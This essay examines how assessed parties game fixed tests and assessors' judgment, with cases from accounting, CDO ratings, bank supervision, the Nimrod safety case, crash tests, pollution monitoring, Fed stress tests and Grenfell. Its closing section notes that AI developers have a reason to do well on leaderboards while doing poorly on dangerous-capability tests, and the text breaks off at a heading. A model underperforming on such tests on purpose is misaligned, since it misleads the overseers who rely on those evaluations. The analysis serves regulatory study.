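In accounting, a company applies the standards to itself and an auditor checks the result. Until 2019, an American company could lease a machine and keep the debt off its balance sheet if the lease passed several tests, including that it covered less than 75% of the machine's useful life. For a machine that would last ten years, a lease of seven years and five months passed this test and a lease of seven and a half years failed. Under the international standard of the time, the test was whether the lease covered the "major part" of the machine's life, and the company and its auditor decided what that meant.

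Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, gave experienced finance executives either a precise or a less precise standard for classifying a hypothetical lease. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which made the company look less indebted. The researchers also varied the strength of the audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts. A strong committee restrained executives who had the precise standard but made no clear difference to the others. The less precise standard probably discouraged aggressive reporting because an executive who can't point to a numerical test may have to defend a personal judgment to a regulator or a court.

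Evidence from real audits is less encouraging. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe cases in which they believed a client had tried to manipulate its reported earnings, and collected 515 cases. Managers tended to arrange transactions so that they just complied when a standard was precise, but to leave the transaction alone and argue for a convenient interpretation when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers had used the method that suited the standard, whether it was precise or imprecise.

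Less precise standards therefore changed how managers gamed the accounts but did not stop them. The auditors could report only the attempts they noticed, so the study cannot show which kind of standard led to more gaming overall. The executives in the experiment may also have expected a tougher challenge than real auditors usually provide.

### Judgment behind a tax rule

Legislators can also keep a precise rule and add judgment as a backup. Tax law has to be fairly precise because millions of people need to know what they owe, but advisers make a living by finding arrangements that satisfy its wording. Many countries have therefore added a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which lets the authorities cancel a tax advantage when a taxpayer has followed the words of the law in a way that defeats its purpose.

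Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. The courts ask whether a transaction produced a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer carried it out for that benefit, and whether the result abuses the provisions the taxpayer relied on. The Supreme Court of Canada applied the rule in *Deans Knight* (2023). After someone acquires control of a company, Canadian law restricts the company's use of its old losses to reduce tax on a new business. Control normally means enough votes to elect most of the board. An investor had made a deal with a company that had about C$90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions. The deal gave the investor much of the practical power that comes with control, but not a majority of the votes. The court accepted that the investor had not acquired control as the law defines it, but disallowed the deductions because the deal defeated the purpose of the restriction.

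This approach can deal with cases like the depot with 49 tonnes of solvent, which a fixed criterion alone cannot. However, a taxpayer who has obeyed every specific rule may still lose their case. The United Kingdom limited that risk when it introduced its own version in 2013. The British rule covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before applying it. This protects people who choose the cheaper of two options that Parliament has offered them, but it also lets through schemes that are merely doubtful. How much avoidance such rules prevent is hard to measure, because there is no record of the schemes that advisers decide not to sell.

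### Conditions for good judgment

In these cases, judgment helped when the assessor could learn something that the measured result did not show. The Gujarat board had signs of pollution besides its own readings, Australian inspectors talked to residents, and the Canadian court could examine a whole deal as well as the vote count. An assessor who can ask questions also needs the expertise to judge the answers, and Europe's car regulators often lacked it.

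Assessors also need a reasonably clear purpose to apply. The groups that negotiated the Australian standards had agreed on what they wanted for residents, and the Canadian court could work out why Parliament had restricted the use of old losses. If people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, telling an assessor to follow a rule's purpose won't settle the disagreement.

The assessed parties did not choose or pay the Gujarat board, the Australian inspectors or the Canadian judges. Companies do pay their auditors, which may help explain why auditors so often accepted a convenient interpretation. Public officials can also be biased or corrupt, so it matters that others can review their decisions. The Gujarat board had to document every action it took against a plant, Australian teams had to give reasons for their ratings, and a taxpayer can appeal to a higher court.

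Judgment also worked alongside a fixed criterion in Gujarat, where officials used it to decide which plants to test against the legal limit, and in tax law, where courts used it to deal with taxpayers who had complied with the letter of a detailed code. The Australian nursing-home standards relied much more on judgment, but the evidence for them is mainly that inspectors agreed with one another.

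## How do assessed parties game judgment?

An assessed party that has no threshold to aim at can still try to sway the person who decides. Economists call this an *influence activity*, a term from Milgrom's (1988) *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, which is about employees and their managers. Changing jobs is costly, so employees have to accept many decisions their managers make after hiring them, and their contracts rarely compensate them for the bad ones. So if a manager has discretion, employees will spend working time trying to influence her.

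Suppose two engineers want a vacant post in Paris, and the company would do equally well with either. Each may spend weeks trying to impress the manager, which gains the company nothing. If the post goes to whoever has worked there longest, both can get on with their jobs. Milgrom concludes that an efficient organisation limits discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to the staff and little to the organisation.

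Safety decisions rarely fit that description, because the public has a lot to lose if the assessor chooses badly. The assessor also has to listen to the assessed party, which usually knows the most about its own product. So some lobbying contains useful information, which she cannot easily separate from the rest.

Under discretionary judgment, the firm in the earlier worked example would split its money between safety and persuasion instead of safety and tuning. If £1,000 spent on consultants sways the assessor more than £1,000 spent on safety, the firm has a reason to hire the consultants. But hiring them is a bigger gamble than tuning was, because there is no published formula.

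An assessed party can game judgment by selecting the evidence. A mining company might commission six surveys of an unstable slope and submit only the four reassuring ones, all of them accurate. It can also send its best engineers to argue with a junior inspector who has one day to read the file. If two offices can approve the mine, it can apply to the more lenient one. It may pay the assessor's fees, or be a company where an inspector hopes to work later, which gives her a reason to be agreeable even if nobody offers her anything.

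The company can also wear down an assessor's resistance with a series of small requests. Suppose a chemical plant inspects a tank every 12 months and asks to lengthen the interval by 10%. The assessor agrees, and a year later the plant asks for another 10%. If she refuses, she has to explain how this request differs from the last. After eight such increases the interval is nearly 26 months, which she would probably have rejected at the start.

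### Credit ratings above the model

Researchers can measure this kind of influence when an assessor calculates a result by formula and then departs from it. Credit rating agencies did this when they rated *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs) before the financial crisis of 2007–08. A CDO borrows money from investors and uses it to buy loans, bonds or securities backed by mortgages. Its debt comes in layers called *tranches*. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so investors in the top one lose money only after everyone below them has lost everything.

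The agencies rated each tranche on a scale from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to riskier grades. An agency first used a statistical model to estimate a loss that the CDO's assets were extremely unlikely to exceed. If that loss was 30%, the AAA tranche could make up at most 70% of the CDO, because the other 30% would absorb the losses. A committee then decided the ratings and could consider factors outside the model, such as the experience of the CDO's manager or insurance against losses.

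Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the model's results with the ratings one leading agency gave to 916 CDOs. Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft of the paper gives the following averages for CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007:

| CDOs | AAA share under the model | Adjustment | AAA share issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 916 | 63.4% | +12.1 points | 75.5% |
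| Fifth with the lowest model share | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the highest model share | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

The agency adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases. The average adjustment grew every year from 2005 and reached 18.2 points in 2007. Griffin and Tang looked for legitimate reasons, but the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments. CDOs with more assets relative to their debts received smaller adjustments, even though they should have been safer.

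The committee seldom cut the model's most generous results, though it raised the harshest. Distrust of the model could have been a reasonable motive for moving extreme results towards the average, but the committee would then have done both. The later downgrades also count against this explanation. AAA tranches with large adjustments suffered more severe downgrades than the rest, even after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue. They should have done no worse if the committee had known something the model missed. In Griffin and Tang's draft, an extra 10 points of adjustment raised the odds of a worse downgrade by roughly 20–40%, depending on what else they took into account. By July 2009 only 37% of the original AAA ratings were intact.

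The agency had also relaxed the criterion itself. It published the default probability it allowed for each grade, but until April 2007 about 91% of AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA. Griffin and Tang calculate that, after accounting for both departures, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

The arrangers of CDOs had several ways to put pressure on the committee, though these comparisons do not show why it was so generous. Arrangers could run the agency's software themselves, so they often knew what the model would produce before they asked for a rating. They could then discuss the assumptions with the agency's analysts and, if they disagreed, pay a small fee and go to another agency. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies made upward adjustments when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.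 So the possibility that an arranger would leave may have affected ratings even when it stayed.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) gives more direct evidence about incentives. It compares two departments of a single agency that had different financial incentives, one that issued ratings and one that monitored the CDOs afterwards. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions about the same CDOs, and those it treated most favourably were more likely to be downgraded. Neither changes in the assets nor the 2007 market collapse explained the difference. The monitoring department had in effect produced an audit measure, but the agency seems to have ignored it.

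The model wasn't a good criterion either. Luo, Tang and Wang (2016), in *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, estimate that with better assumptions and data, the models would have allowed 13% less AAA debt on average. Arrangers also designed many of these products to get high ratings, according to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), so they were gaming the models as well. The committee could have used its judgment to correct the model's optimistic results, but it usually made them more optimistic. CDOs built from mortgage-backed and similar securities later accounted for 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide, including $34.1 billion at Citigroup.

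### Two supervisors for the same bank

An assessor can be lenient even if the assessed party does nothing to influence her. An American bank with a state charter has both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most state-chartered banks that are fairly small and in good condition, usually switching every 12 or 18 months. Examiners score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. They also give an overall score, which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge with another bank.

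Supervisors are normally hard to compare because banks choose their own, so a lenient one may attract especially weak or strong banks. The rotation removes this problem because the schedule determines who examines a bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used it in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013; final version 2014) to compare the scores that the same banks received between 1996 and 2010.

Federal supervisors were about twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade a bank under the same rules. State supervisors then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The difference appeared in all six parts of the score and was largest for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Some banks also improved their figures shortly before a federal examination. This would have made the federal scores more favourable, so the true difference in toughness may be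 larger than measured.

Other evidence suggests that the lenient state supervisors were often wrong, rather than the federal supervisors being too harsh. States whose supervisors were lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government assistance they received in the financial crisis. The larger the difference between a bank's federal and state scores, the more likely it was to fail later. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of scores, because states and banks differ in many other ways.

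Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy. Local unemployment had the largest effect, so supervisors were most lenient when banks were under the most strain. Some states also lacked money and skilled staff. A 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* named the industry's influence over its regulators as a partial explanation, but the 2013 version found no support for corruption as a cause, including the prospect of later jobs in banking. Later hiring should therefore not be assumed to be the main reason for lenient supervision, at least in American banking.

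A bank can seek out a supervisor who is already sympathetic. It can switch between a state and a national charter, and state banking departments often advertise how accessible they are. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient that state's supervisors were.

### The Nimrod safety case

Bank examiners visit the bank and read its files, but some assessors rely largely on a document that the assessed party has written or paid for. One such document is the *safety case*, an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It lists the hazards and explains how each is controlled, and an assessor decides whether the argument is convincing. The evidence can include test results, history, analysis and expert judgment, according to guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence (2007). Safety cases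 are attractive because they can address hazards specific to one aircraft or reactor, which a standard test might miss.

The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Four years later, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a duct that carried very hot air between the engines. The duct had run close to the fuel system since about 1969, in a part of the plane with no automatic fire suppression.

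The Nimrod's safety case had been complete since March 2005. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case presented the plane as safe when it was not, and that preparing it properly would have prevented the accident.

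BAE Systems, whose predecessors had designed and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two stages. Haddon-Cave's report into the loss of the aircraft found that the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task properly and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully. It later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. In response to the inquiry, BAE Systems said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems,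 QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

The reviewers missed the fault largely because most people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. Even when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, they did not become more cautious. Haddon-Cave added in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal. He also said that the crews and engineers at the plane's home base had no part in the safety case, and that few of them knew it existed. The final approval took place during a PowerPoint presentation.

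Only part of this was gaming. BAE Systems did select the evidence its customer saw at the handover, but the project team and QinetiQ seem to have been careless. Haddon-Cave blamed "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism" for the whole affair. Still, an assessor who does not read the evidence makes gaming very easy.

### Was the method to blame?

Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. According to Haddon-Cave's 2009 statement on the Nimrod Review, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

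The strongest point in the method's favour is that BAE Systems' work listed the fatal hazard and left it open, so anyone who read the reports and asked about the open hazards could have found it. A standard test of the Nimrod would have revealed the danger only if the test's designers had thought of fuel reaching that duct.

However, the same failures had already appeared in the rail industry. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash heard that safety cases were bureaucratic, that operators relied on outside experts to write them, and that auditors followed paper trails without asking whether the case itself was adequate. Some of these problems seem to follow from the method. The people who write a safety case set out to argue that the system is safe, so they have little reason to look for evidence that it isn't. Longer and more technical documents also take an assessor more work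 to challenge. Haddon-Cave warned that even diagrams of the argument could be elaborate enough to give readers false comfort.

He also wanted the military to write safety cases itself instead of outsourcing them to industry. That made sense for the RAF, because its own crews could die if the argument was wrong. The advice is harder to apply to a private company that imposes risks on other people, such as an AI developer writing a risk report on its own model, because an in-house author works for the assessed party.

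### Proving that an assessor was too lenient

Gaming a numerical target often leaves a trace in the data, such as the spike at eight minutes in English ambulance response times. A lenient judgment usually looks the same as an honest one, because competent people can read the same file and disagree. An assessor accused of leniency can reply that she weighed the evidence differently.

The studies above got round this only because of unusual circumstances. The rating agency had kept its model's results alongside its committee's decisions. American law required two supervisors to take turns examining the same banks. In the Nimrod case, 14 people had died and a long inquiry examined how others had made their decisions. Even documents may not help much. American regulators examined more than two million emails from the rating agencies, but Griffin and Tang report that there was little evidence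 of mishandling beyond a few embarrassing messages.

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to prove leniency. Between March and August 2020, two agencies downgraded about 25% of the corporate loans held by one type of CDO, but only about 2% of the CDOs' own debt by value. Nobody would expect the two percentages to match, because the lower tranches exist to absorb losses. Griffin and Nickerson (2020), in *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*, found no evidence that the additional risk fell disproportionately on those tranches, which might have justified leaving the higher ones alone. But a critic still has to reconstruct the agency's reasoning to show that 2% was too low.

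Waiting for accidents doesn't settle the matter either if they are rare. Suppose an assessor approves 20 plants and believes each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, when the true chance is 1 in 200. The plants are five times as dangerous as she thinks, but there is still a 37% chance that none of them will have a serious accident in ten years. If she were right about the risk, there would be an 18% chance of at least one in that time. The public therefore couldn't learn much about her judgment from either a clean record or a single serious accident.

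A numerical forecast of a rare event is just as hard to check, but it can be wrong by a definite amount, as the German banks' default forecasts were. The Nimrod team's word "Tolerable" did not commit anyone to a failure rate. If an assessor never states how much risk she is accepting, even a thousand outcomes may not show that she accepted too much.

### When is a fixed criterion safer?

Whether discretion works better than a fixed test depends on how often assessors give in to influence. Suppose that out of every 100 dangerous products, a crude and partly gamed test lets through 10, an assessor who resists influence lets through 4, and one who gives in lets through 25. Discretion then does better on average only if fewer than about 29% of assessors give in. A regulator could estimate the test's error rate by examining a sample of approved products more closely. Learning how many assessors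 give in would be much harder, so the regulator might keep a poor system of judgment for years, believing it was good.

A fixed criterion, even a fairly crude one, is therefore likely to be safer where the assessed party supplies most of the evidence and can switch to another assessor, and where mistakes take years to come to light. CDO ratings met all these conditions. The case for discretion is stronger where the assessor gathers her own evidence and the party cannot replace her, as with the pollution inspectors in Gujarat. It is also stronger where nearly every dangerous product passes the available test, since an assessor who sometimes gives in may still catch more of them.

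An assessor can keep some of the advantages of discretion and still leave a record if she writes down the result of a fixed model or test before deciding, then notes how far she departed from it and why. If 84% of her departures favour the assessed party, somebody can ask for an explanation before the losses occur.

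## Do secret, random or independently run tests help?

A regulator who distrusts both published tests and assessors' judgment can keep a fixed criterion but hide the details of the test, pick the test at random, or have somebody independent run it. The assessed parties in the earlier cases could game the criterion because they knew how the assessor would calculate the result, and usually because they did some of the measuring themselves. Hiding or randomizing the test takes away that knowledge, and an independent tester does the measuring instead.

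In the earlier worked example, a firm could pass a safety test by spending 4 on tuning its product, although real safety would have cost 8. Suppose the regulator now has *n* different tests with the same pass mark. Real safety counts in all of them, but each needs its own tuning. Passing them all by tuning costs 4*n*, while passing them honestly still costs 8. The costs are equal with two tests, but with three, tuning costs 12, so honest work is cheaper. Mixing the two also costs more than honest work, because every 1 the firm cuts from its spending on real safety requires 0.5 more on tuning for each of the three tests, or 1.5 in total.

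The regulator can pick one of the three tests at random once the product is finished, instead of running all three. A firm that has tuned its product for only one test then has a one-in-three chance of passing. Spending 4 on that chance makes sense only if passing is worth more than 12 to the firm, and a firm that values passing that much does better to spend 8 and be sure of passing.

This depends on each test needing its own tuning. Software that recognises the rollers in an emissions laboratory will work however many speed patterns the regulator adds. It also depends on limiting the number of attempts. A firm that can resubmit its product for free can tune for one test and keep applying until the regulator picks that test, which will take three tries on average.

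### When to announce what will be tested

Secrecy can backfire if the expected penalty is too small to deter the people being tested. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains why by comparing exams to speed traps. Suppose the police can watch 10 of a county's 100 roads, and the fine is £200. If drivers know which roads the police are watching, they slow down there and speed on the other 90. If they don't know, speeding on any road carries a 10% chance of a fine, or an expected fine of £20. A driver who saves time worth £15 by speeding on a road will therefore obey the limit on all 100. But a driver who saves time worth £30 will speed on all 100, and the police would have done better to announce which 10 they were watching.

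An earlier version of the paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), concludes that the police should keep their locations secret when there are many officers or when the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding. Lazear applies the same reasoning to schools. Pupils who find learning hard may give up if anything could be on the exam, so they learn more when they know exactly what it will cover. More advanced pupils will study the whole subject if the exam is less specific.

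A car maker or bank that faces a serious penalty is more like the advanced pupil. The other case can still matter for safety, depending on what happens to a firm that gives up. The public is no worse protected if the failed product stays off the market, but if the firm pays a modest fine and keeps selling, a secret test may produce less safety than an announced one.

The police can also combine the two approaches. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional, randomly timed periods of especially heavy surveillance. A force too small to deter drivers everywhere can still deter them where it concentrates its officers.

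An assessor can also publish the tests but hide how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker who has two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. For example, a nursing-home manager might have 10 units of effort to divide between hygiene and staff training. If both count equally and she finds hygiene slightly easier, she puts all her effort into hygiene. If a hidden coin toss decides which one counts, concentrating on hygiene gives her a score of either 10 or 0, while an even split guarantees her 5. If she dislikes risk, she will then put effort into both.

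Hidden weights expose the manager to more risk, and she may want higher pay to accept it. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions under which hiding the weights is still better than disclosing them. But hiding them works only on people who dislike risk. A manager who cared only about her average score would go back to doing whichever task was easier. A large company with many products may be almost as indifferent to risk, since good and bad luck across its products tend to cancel out.

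### Crash tests on one side of the car

American crash tests show what can happen when everyone knows exactly where the test will strike. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates new cars for buyers. By 2012 nearly all of them did well in its long-running frontal test, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. The institute had found that about a quarter of the crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars were "small overlap" crashes, in which only a corner of the front hits something. So it began driving cars at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that covered a quarter of the car's width on the driver's side.

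Car makers responded by improving their designs. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, then repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating of "good" on the driver's side, the side that counted toward the rating. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one performed well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side, and the others ranged from poor to acceptable. Seven models are a small sample.

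The improvements on the driver's side were real. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that a driver in a car rated good is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one rated poor. Starting with the driver may also have made sense, since many cars on the road carry no front passenger. But a buyer who saw a good rating would probably have assumed it applied to both front seats.

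The institute responded with a passenger-side test in 2017 because some manufacturers were giving that side "short shrift", according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). A car needed a good or acceptable rating in this test to qualify for the institute's highest award in 2018. Ten midsize cars earned good ratings, so their makers could evidently protect passengers once they had a reason to.

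The institute could have given carmakers a reason to strengthen both sides from the start by tossing a coin for each model to decide which side to crash. This would not have destroyed any more cars, and a maker who strengthened only one side would have had a 50% chance of a bad rating. But it would have been unfair, because two cars with the same weakness could have received opposite ratings.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

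The timing of a test can be as predictable as its location. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-quality monitors take a reading only every sixth day. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure the air around these monitors every day and found that it was significantly worse when the monitors were off. Weekly patterns in traffic or factory work are unlikely to explain the difference, because a six-day cycle falls on each day of the week equally often.

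Zou found that pollution fell briefly on monitored days, especially in periods of high pollution, when a city was more likely to break the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. Warnings can protect people's health, but people need them just as much on unmonitored days. The pattern suggests that local governments helped coordinate the temporary reductions.

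Monitoring on random days could make gaming harder without requiring more readings, but local governments often run the monitors, so they would have to know the dates. They may also be able to stop a monitor from recording on a bad day. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that tended to be out of action when local authorities were predicting high pollution. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Most areas showed no such pattern, but a random schedule would not solve the problem where it exists. Satellite measurements could, because local governments don't control the satellite.

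### Should the Federal Reserve publish its stress tests?

Banks have more reason than car makers to complain about a test they can't see, because the result determines how much capital they must hold. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) introduced stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis. Every year it describes an imaginary recession and uses its own models to project how far each large bank's capital would fall. A larger projected fall usually means the bank must hold more capital in normal times.

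The German banks described earlier could understate their risks because they built the models. An American bank can't do that in a stress test, but if it knew which assets' risks the Fed's models understate, it could choose those assets. The Fed therefore kept most of the details secret. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains that the Fed published only a broad description of the models until 2018. From 2019 it gave more information about certain equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loans, but it still did not reveal the models in full.

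*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) presents a theory in which revealing the regulator's models leads to gaming, but keeping them secret can make banks avoid investments that would benefit society, because they are afraid of failing the test. Suppose a bank could earn $5 million from sound loans to small businesses, and failing the test would cost it $12 million. If it thinks the loans give it a 50% chance of failing, the expected cost is $6 million, which is more than the loans would earn, so it won't make them.

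The regulator can encourage such lending by making the test easier. If the chance of failing fell to 25%, the expected cost would be $3 million and the bank would make the loans. But an easier test is also more likely to pass a bank with too little capital. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be the best policy, for example if capital shortfalls do not cause much harm. Their analysis gives no general reason to prefer either complete secrecy or complete openness.

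The banks argued mainly about fairness. Industry groups sued the Fed in December 2024, demanding more transparency and a say in how it designed the tests. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and invite public comment on them and on each year's imaginary recession. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, complained that the tests had produced unreasonable swings from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports. This objection is serious because a bank that can't see a model can't point out a mistake in it, and a mistake could force the bank to hold billions of dollars more capital than it should. The industry groups also argued that an open process would match capital requirements more closely to risk, according to SIFMA's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* (2026).

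Michael Barr, a governor of the Fed, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into riskier assets wherever the published models underestimated the risk. They could also adjust their balance sheets just for the test, or buy temporary loss protection that they could not realistically maintain in a crisis. If many banks bought the same favourably treated assets, this could create a new risk to the whole financial system. Barr also expected banks to put less effort into their own risk management and rely on the Fed's models instead.

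Barr also objected that banks could influence the regulator. Banks will object to the parts of a model that exaggerate their risks and keep quiet about the parts that underestimate them. If the Fed responds to the comments it receives, its models will gradually become more lenient even if every comment is correct. The proposal already included changes to three models that would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion in total. The Fed expected changes to a fourth model, which projects banks' income, to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new income model would rely on the industry's own estimates.

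People who favour disclosure reply that bank examiners can watch for suspicious changes in what banks own, according to Hintze (2026). That would back up a published test with judgment, much as courts do with tax avoidance. Examiners could catch a bank that rearranged its assets just before the test and changed them back afterwards. They would find it harder to challenge a bank that had gradually bought more of some asset and could give an ordinary business reason.

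The law firm Orrick (2025) reports that Barr preferred to stop using the Fed's stress test to set capital requirements automatically. The Fed could then change its models and hypothetical recessions freely, and use the results to supervise banks. Banks would have less reason to game the test and a weaker claim to see every detail of it. But supervisors would have to persuade or order a weak bank to raise more capital.

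The Fed briefly did something similar. In February 2026 it voted to leave existing capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the 2026 test had no immediate effect on the requirements. Barr (2026) dissented again, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that they were already out of date. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, by the journalist Kyle Campbell (2026), reports that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since a reform in 2020. Barr had described the hypothetical recession proposed for that year as mild by past standards, so the smaller fall doesn't show that the banks had become safer.

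The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr opposed. It will now invite comments every year on the imaginary recession and on significant changes to the models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's requirement on the average of two years' results. Bao Yilong (2026) reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

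Barr noted that the Fed conceded in its proposal that gaming would increase, but did not estimate by how much. Nobody yet knows how large the effect will be, and the decision is hard to reverse because the Fed cannot make a published model secret again until it has changed the model substantially. A more cautious regulator could have first shown the models to a few outside experts who promised to keep them confidential. Banks would then have had an independent check for mistakes without learning which assets to buy, although they would have had to trust the experts.

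### Who chooses and pays the tester?

Independent testing and secrecy solve different problems. Car makers could not change the institute's crash-test results, but they still knew which side of the car the barrier would hit. An assessed party that chooses its own tester may be able to game the result without knowing much about the test.

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where many factories must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to please them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some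 of these auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came mainly from their incentives, not their skill or honesty.

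The plants then cut their pollution by 28%. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the Gujarat regulator mostly punished extreme violations. Accurate reports might have achieved much less under a regulator that ignored them. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether random assignment would have worked without the central fund or the repeat measurements.

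A manufacturer that commissions a test can manipulate it even if somebody else runs it, as happened with Britain's fire tests on building materials. In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The tower's recently fitted cladding panels had a highly flammable plastic core, and the insulation behind them was combustible. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in 2024, found that manufacturers had manipulated fire tests and misled customers about the results.

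Arconic, which made the panels, sold them in two forms. Builders could rivet them on flat or fold them into shallow boxes called cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower. In Arconic's own tests the cassettes performed far worse, but the company did not tell the British body that certified the panels, and the certificate covered both forms.

Celotex made most of the insulation. Its product failed a large-scale fire test on a model wall in early 2014. For a second test a few months later, the company added fire-resistant boards near the wall's temperature sensors, and the wall passed. The test report did not mention the boards, and Celotex marketed the insulation as suitable for tall buildings. The Building Research Establishment, a privatised government laboratory, ran the test, and the inquiry found that it had been complicit.

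Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation on the tower, relied for years on a 2005 test. It had since changed the product, and walls containing the new version had failed later tests.

In each case the manufacturer decided what to test and which results to disclose. An honest laboratory could have insisted on mentioning the extra boards in its report, but it could not have stopped Arconic from withholding a bad result or Kingspan from citing an old one. AI developers have similar control when they commission outside assessments of their models.

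Selective disclosure can mislead people even if every test is fair. Suppose a wall has a 20% chance of passing a fire test each time. If its manufacturer can pay for five tests and publish only the best result, it has a 67% chance of getting a pass to advertise. The inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator the full testing history of any product they want certified, so that the regulator would see any failures as well as the pass.

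## How do AI developers shape models and tests around published thresholds?

An AI developer wants the same model to score high on some tests and low on others, whereas a school wants only high scores and a car maker only low ones. A high rank on a public leaderboard for tasks such as coding attracts customers and investors, while a low score on a test of dangerous abilities avoids cost and delay. The abilities overlap, since a model that finds software faults well enough to repair them can probably also find faults to attack. So a developer has a reason to work hard on one test and put little effort into another that measures much the same ability.

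### Choosing which version to test

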